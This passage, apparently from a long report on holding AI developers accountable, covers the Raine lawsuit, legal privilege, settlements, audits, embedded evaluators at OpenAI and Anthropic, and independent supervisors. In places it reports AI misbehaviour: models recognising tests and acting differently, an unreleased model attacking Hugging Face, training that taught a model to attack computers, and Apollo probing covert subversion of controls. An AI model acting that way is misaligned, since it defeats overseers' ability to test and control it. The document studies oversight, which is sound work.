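*Raine v. OpenAI* depends more directly on a safety decision. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also repeat the allegation that OpenAI compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 reply, it said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

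In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. They compared successive versions of the company's rules for how its models should behave.

| Version | Treatment of self-harm, as the parents describe it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The model should refuse to discuss it |
| May 2024, days before GPT-4o came out | The model should not change the subject or end the conversation |
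| February 2025 | The subject moves from a list of forbidden content to situations that need care |

OpenAI published these documents, so anyone can check that the wording changed and when. But the family's description omits that the same passage of the May 2024 version also told the model never to encourage or enable self-harm, and to suggest sources of help.

The documents can't show why the wording changed. The parents allege that OpenAI wanted people to keep using the product. Its staff may instead have thought that an abrupt refusal would leave a distressed person alone. A court would need the drafts, the comments on them, and the name of whoever approved each version to decide between these motives. It would also need test results, because the written rule doesn't establish how the model behaved in a long conversation.

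A company that publishes every version of its rules makes this kind of lawsuit easier to bring. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to keep their rules private. This is an argument for requiring every large developer to publish its rules, so that companies aren't put at a disadvantage for doing so.

### Privilege, deletion and settlement

American companies can usually refuse to disclose confidential conversations with their lawyers about legal advice, and can often withhold documents written to prepare for a lawsuit. A company that expects to be sued may therefore ask its lawyers to run the post-mortem. The protection covers what people told the lawyers but not the underlying facts, so an engineer questioned under oath still has to say when he repaired the network.

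Courts sometimes reject the claim of privilege. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from a security firm. A court ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs suing over the breach, partly because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. The ruling also made companies more careful about what they put in writing. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who studied how lawyers handle such breaches, found that some lawyers now tell investigators not to write a final report.

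The law on transport accidents offers a partial remedy. People suing for damages in the United States cannot use the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause as evidence, but they can use much of the factual material. This lets investigators explain an accident frankly without their conclusions deciding a lawsuit. A similar rule for AI incidents might lead to better post-mortems, as long as victims could still obtain the logs and messages.

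Deletion is a simpler obstacle. Someone who expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, but many messages disappear before anyone expects one. Sutskever testified that he had sent his memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Google let employees' chats delete themselves after its duty to keep them had begun, and when the games company Epic took it to trial in 2023, the judge told jurors they could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google. That instruction penalises the company but doesn't restore the messages, so an investigator still can't find out who wrote them.

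Most lawsuits end in a settlement, often before the public sees the documents. Let p be the chance that the plaintiff wins, D the damages, and l and L the legal costs that she and the company would each pay for a trial. Let R be the harm to the company if its documents become public. She will accept anything above pD − l, and the company will pay up to pD + L + R. The range of possible deals is therefore

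(pD + L + R) − (pD − l) = L + l + R.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 50 per cent chance of winning 10 million dollars, and a trial would cost her 1 million and the company 2 million. They can settle for anything between 4 and 7 million. If the documents coming out in court would cost the company another 20 million, it will pay up to 27 million. So the more damaging the documents are, the wider the range of settlements that would keep them out of court.

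Lawsuits over social media have followed this course. Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one teenager days before a trial in October 2026 and with another after jury selection began. The trial was meant to guide thousands of similar cases. In the first such trial, in March, a jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent.

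A family with medical bills can't be expected to refuse a 27 million dollar settlement so that researchers can read a company's messages. A state attorney general can more easily make publication a condition of settling, and the eight states suing OpenAI could do so.

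## What audits and outside evaluators can establish

An auditor can examine a company's records without a lawsuit. She uses stated criteria to assess claims, records or practices that she did not produce, and how much she learns about responsibility depends on those criteria.

Suppose the company in the hospital example invites an auditor to look at its release. She could try to answer any of four questions.

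| Question | What she compares | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe? | The model's behaviour, with an acceptable level of risk in a stated use | The model itself, with and without its safeguards, and details of where people will use it |
| Did staff follow the rules? | What staff did, with the safety framework in force that day | The right version of the framework, dated approvals, test logs |
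| Was the decision process sound? | How people decided, with a standard for careful decisions | Decision records, drafts, messages, interviews with people who objected |
| Are the published claims true? | The system card, with the underlying results | Raw results, including those of tests the company left out |

Whether people followed the rules, whether the rules were adequate, and whether the model is safe are separate questions. An executive could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model because the rules were weak, or ignore every warning and release a harmless one. A system card could accurately report that ten intrusion attempts failed but give readers little information about the model. When OpenAI said it had not cut corners in testing GPT-4o, it was denying that staff had broken the rules. The employees who complained about having only a week were criticising the process.

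The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing the model by independent methods. An auditor who reads the logs of the engineer's ten attempts can confirm that she reported them accurately. To find out whether ten were enough, the auditor would have to run new attempts, preferably many more.

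Testing only the finished model misses many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm during internal deployment, long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, because no test of a finished product could have stopped an attack by an unreleased research model.

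### Auditors on the company's payroll

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an early method for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it. It has five stages:

1. In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
2. In mapping, they find out who is building the system and how those people work together, partly by interviewing them.
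3. In artifact collection, they gather the project's documents, such as checklists and model cards.
4. In testing, they try to make the system fail in the ways they are worried about.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and write a plan to fix the problems.

Mapping is the most useful stage for establishing responsibility, because auditors interview people before anything has gone wrong, when those people still remember what they did and have less reason to defend it. The method suits a product with a specific purpose better than a frontier model, which customers may use for thousands of purposes that nobody listed during scoping.

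Internal auditors know the company and can see confidential material, but they also depend on it for their salaries. One way to protect them is the "three lines of defence", an arrangement common in banking. The first line is the managers who run the work and are responsible for its risks. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge those managers. The third is the internal auditors, who check the other two lines and report to the board so that the chief executive cannot easily suppress their findings.

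Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that AI companies adopt this arrangement, partly to find risks that nobody was managing. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group resembles a second line. It could not serve as a third, because the chief executive appoints its members and decides whether to accept their advice. Extra lines also bring back the bystander's problem, since people in each line may be less careful if they expect another line to catch mistakes.

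### How much an outside audit can assure

An outside evaluator has fewer ties to the company but needs its permission to see non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which third parties with deep and secure access to such information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

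| Level | Access | What the auditor can speak to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides | The properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Enough to check more of what other auditors would assume | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
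| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same, without having to trust the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor's access can include a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor at AAL-1 would probably never learn who approved the restart of OpenAI's large training run on 28 August. At AAL-2, she might read the Safety Advisory Group's records and question its members, but she might not notice if someone had removed a document.

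Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor's finding that a model is safe as a chatbot should expire once engineers give the model access to a command line.

Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if companies followed the paper's advice. But its proposals would also constrain auditors, who would have to disclose their financial ties, accept standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient reviewer, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and be audited by a separate body.

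Some evaluators had begun to examine whole companies by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers provided their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored those models. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the access of an employee. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Such reviewers, known as embedded evaluators, could in principle watch decisions being made instead of reconstructing them later.

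Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

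Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. A right to approve reports is a form of editorial control, so Anthropic's position on new firms does not match what Amodei promised.

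An earlier exercise shows why it matters whether an evaluator can disclose redactions. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently say that it had, so readers could not tell whether anything had been removed.

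### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment was still under discussion |
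| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi reproduces the four claims that Apollo will test:

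- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Subversion here means that a model undermines the training or controls meant to keep it or its successors working as intended. Apollo had argued for this design in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposed that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Falsifying them is easier, since one clear attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. If Apollo finds none, readers will need to know how many transcripts it searched and who chose them.

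Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it may ask for more. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

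The rule on staff statements may be the most restrictive one for an investigator trying to assign responsibility. Suppose a research lead tells Apollo that her manager pressed her to ignore a warning. Apollo can use a message that supports her account, but if the manager only spoke to her, there may be no record, and their employer decides whether to confirm what she said. She may also hesitate to speak after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over sharing information.

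The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or acting on a grudge, and a careful auditor would look for corroboration anyway. But it would be fairer to let Apollo publish an unconfirmed account, without names, and label it as unconfirmed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows that terms differ between assessors. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, without payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so at least one body above the chief executive will see what the public does not. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

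Thezvi complains that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects mostly examine whether models are safe and whether OpenAI's tests would detect unsafe ones. If the run METR is examining is the one OpenAI restarted on 28 August, METR may learn a lot about how the model behaved without asking who approved the restart. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to examining a decision process because it should cover how test results influence releases.

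By December, there was friction between Apollo and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may not be able to settle all four claims. The account comes from a small outlet and gives mainly Apollo's side, but Apollo has the right to describe the limits on its work, so readers should be able to check the account against the final reports.

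### Trade secrets and inconvenient findings

The companies have a case for confidentiality. An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could carry that knowledge to a competitor, and Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two of them at once. Details of a weak safeguard could help criminals until someone fixes it. A company that feared losing its secrets might also refuse all outside evaluators, and the public would then learn even less. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

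But information a company wants to keep secret can also be evidence. If a scoring procedure taught a model to attack computers, it is both a valuable training method and the explanation of the harm. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint. She notes that none of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. In the invented case of the restarted evaluation, the chat thread was the only independent check on whether Ines Duarte's record was true.

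Evaluators may also soften their reports to keep their access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, when they drafted and redacted their review of the Hugging Face incident, they considered the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders. That concern could affect a report even without any threat from OpenAI.

Confidentiality is easiest to defend when someone independent sees the full report and the public can at least learn that something is missing. Apollo's and Transluce's terms partly meet these conditions. Confidentiality is harder to defend when the company also chooses the question, the staff and the documents, because the report can then be complete and accurate but cover only a part of the company where nothing went wrong.

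### A supervisor with the power to stop

Even an evaluator with perfect access can only warn, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor, an independent team inside each frontier developer. The team would have the same access as an employee, funding that the developer does not control, and the authority to halt certain actions.

All participating companies would pay into a shared fund managed by an independent body. A supervisor with a concern would first take it to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. After the last step, she could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. She would not report to the chief executive, who therefore could not dismiss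 her.

A contract could give a supervisor this power before any law did. But the company could refuse to renew the contract after an expensive stop, or negotiate a list so narrow that the supervisor never had reason to use the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise both dangers and suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays her pension.

The power would also make the supervisor responsible for any stop she failed to order, like a manager who could have blocked the restart on 7 July. Executives might then defend themselves by saying she had raised no objection. Her contract should state that her silence is not approval. Otherwise, the company will have added another person to a decision for which too many people already share responsibility.

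### The comparison with banks

Rosenbacke and colleagues model the supervisor on a bank supervisor, whose budget does not depend on the bank's goodwill. She can ask questions, then issue warnings, then give orders, and finally withdraw the bank's licence. The bank usually responds to the weaker measures because it knows she can take stronger ones.

Credit Suisse is a difficult case for this argument. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, and its rival UBS agreed to take it over. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had voiced concerns about the bank for years and used many of its broad powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues say it never used the strongest. They conclude that a supervisor must have powers and also use them.

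A bank supervisor might hesitate to withdraw a large bank's licence because doing so can cause the very panic she wants to prevent. Pausing a training run is much less drastic, since the company can usually resume it, so an AI supervisor might find her strongest power easier to use. But an AI supervisor who sits beside the same engineers every day may become as accommodating as the Swiss regulator FINMA was with Credit Suisse. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA in 2024 for giving the bank generous relief from capital rules.

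Deciding when to act is also harder for an AI supervisor than for a bank supervisor. Banks have to meet numerical requirements for capital and cash, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a model will obey its developers. Even for banks, meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee safety. Four days before Credit Suisse was taken over, FINMA and the Swiss central bank announced that it met its capital and liquidity requirements.

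Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the New York clearing house to answer the objection that AI supervision would lack a legal basis. Before the United States had a central bank, this association examined its member banks when rumours spread, and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the clearing house to settle payments with other banks. An AI developer that left a voluntary supervisor, by contrast, would lose some reputation but could keep training models. The history therefore supports starting with a contract only if leaving it would hurt the company.

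### Time to build and time to check

A supervisor also needs enough time to understand a model before the next one replaces it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two durations for each generation of models. The "time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The "time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. A separate independent body sets the requirements for that review in advance.

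Suppose a company builds a new model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. After two years the company has built six models, and the team has reviewed three. A second team would let the company catch up and review every model, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready, because adding teams doesn't shorten the time each review takes.

The company therefore also has to publish, in advance, what reviewers must finish before it takes the next step. With a single review team, it could release a model every six months if reviewers must approve each release, but could build one only every ten months if they must approve before the next training run begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings carried from one model to the next. OpenAI arguably had review debt by August, because it restarted its large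 training run two days after publishing a list of remedies that were mostly unfinished.

They do not treat either number as a measure of safety, since a long review can still be poor. A company can also start timing the building late or define the review so narrowly that it ends early, so they want the supervisor to time both.

EconoTimes reports that in December Anthropic began requiring its researchers to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model. The wait guarantees some time for checks, but it can end before they are finished.

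### Decisions that left no record

Auditors often start with a sample. If a company has a register of 52 approved restarts, an auditor might choose ten and ask to see the evidence for each. She could learn whether those records are accurate, but even if she checked all 52, her sample would not include a restart that nobody recorded.

To find those, she has to work in the other direction, as financial auditors do when they look for missing entries. She starts with a log that the decision makers did not write and looks for a matching record of each decision. If the computer system shows 60 restarts and eight have no recorded approval, she can ask whoever started those eight who gave permission. If the company's rules required a record, the missing record is itself a finding, but it does not establish whether someone approved the restart in conversation or nobody considered the question.

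Even this method misses many failures to act. When the research lead saw a worrying result and let training continue, the system had no new event to log. The auditor could search for every test result above a certain level and ask what people did about it, but only if someone ran the test and saved the result.

Pressure on reviewers is even harder to establish afterwards. A chief executive may not need to tell anyone to hurry a review, because everyone knows the launch date and remembers what happened to the last person who asked for a delay. An auditor can compare the dates of the announcement and the tests, look for changes between drafts, and question people separately. If five reviewers independently say they were afraid to ask for more time, she has good evidence that they were. She may still be unable to tell whether the chief executive intended this, and an evaluator who can meet only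 approved employees may never hear about it.
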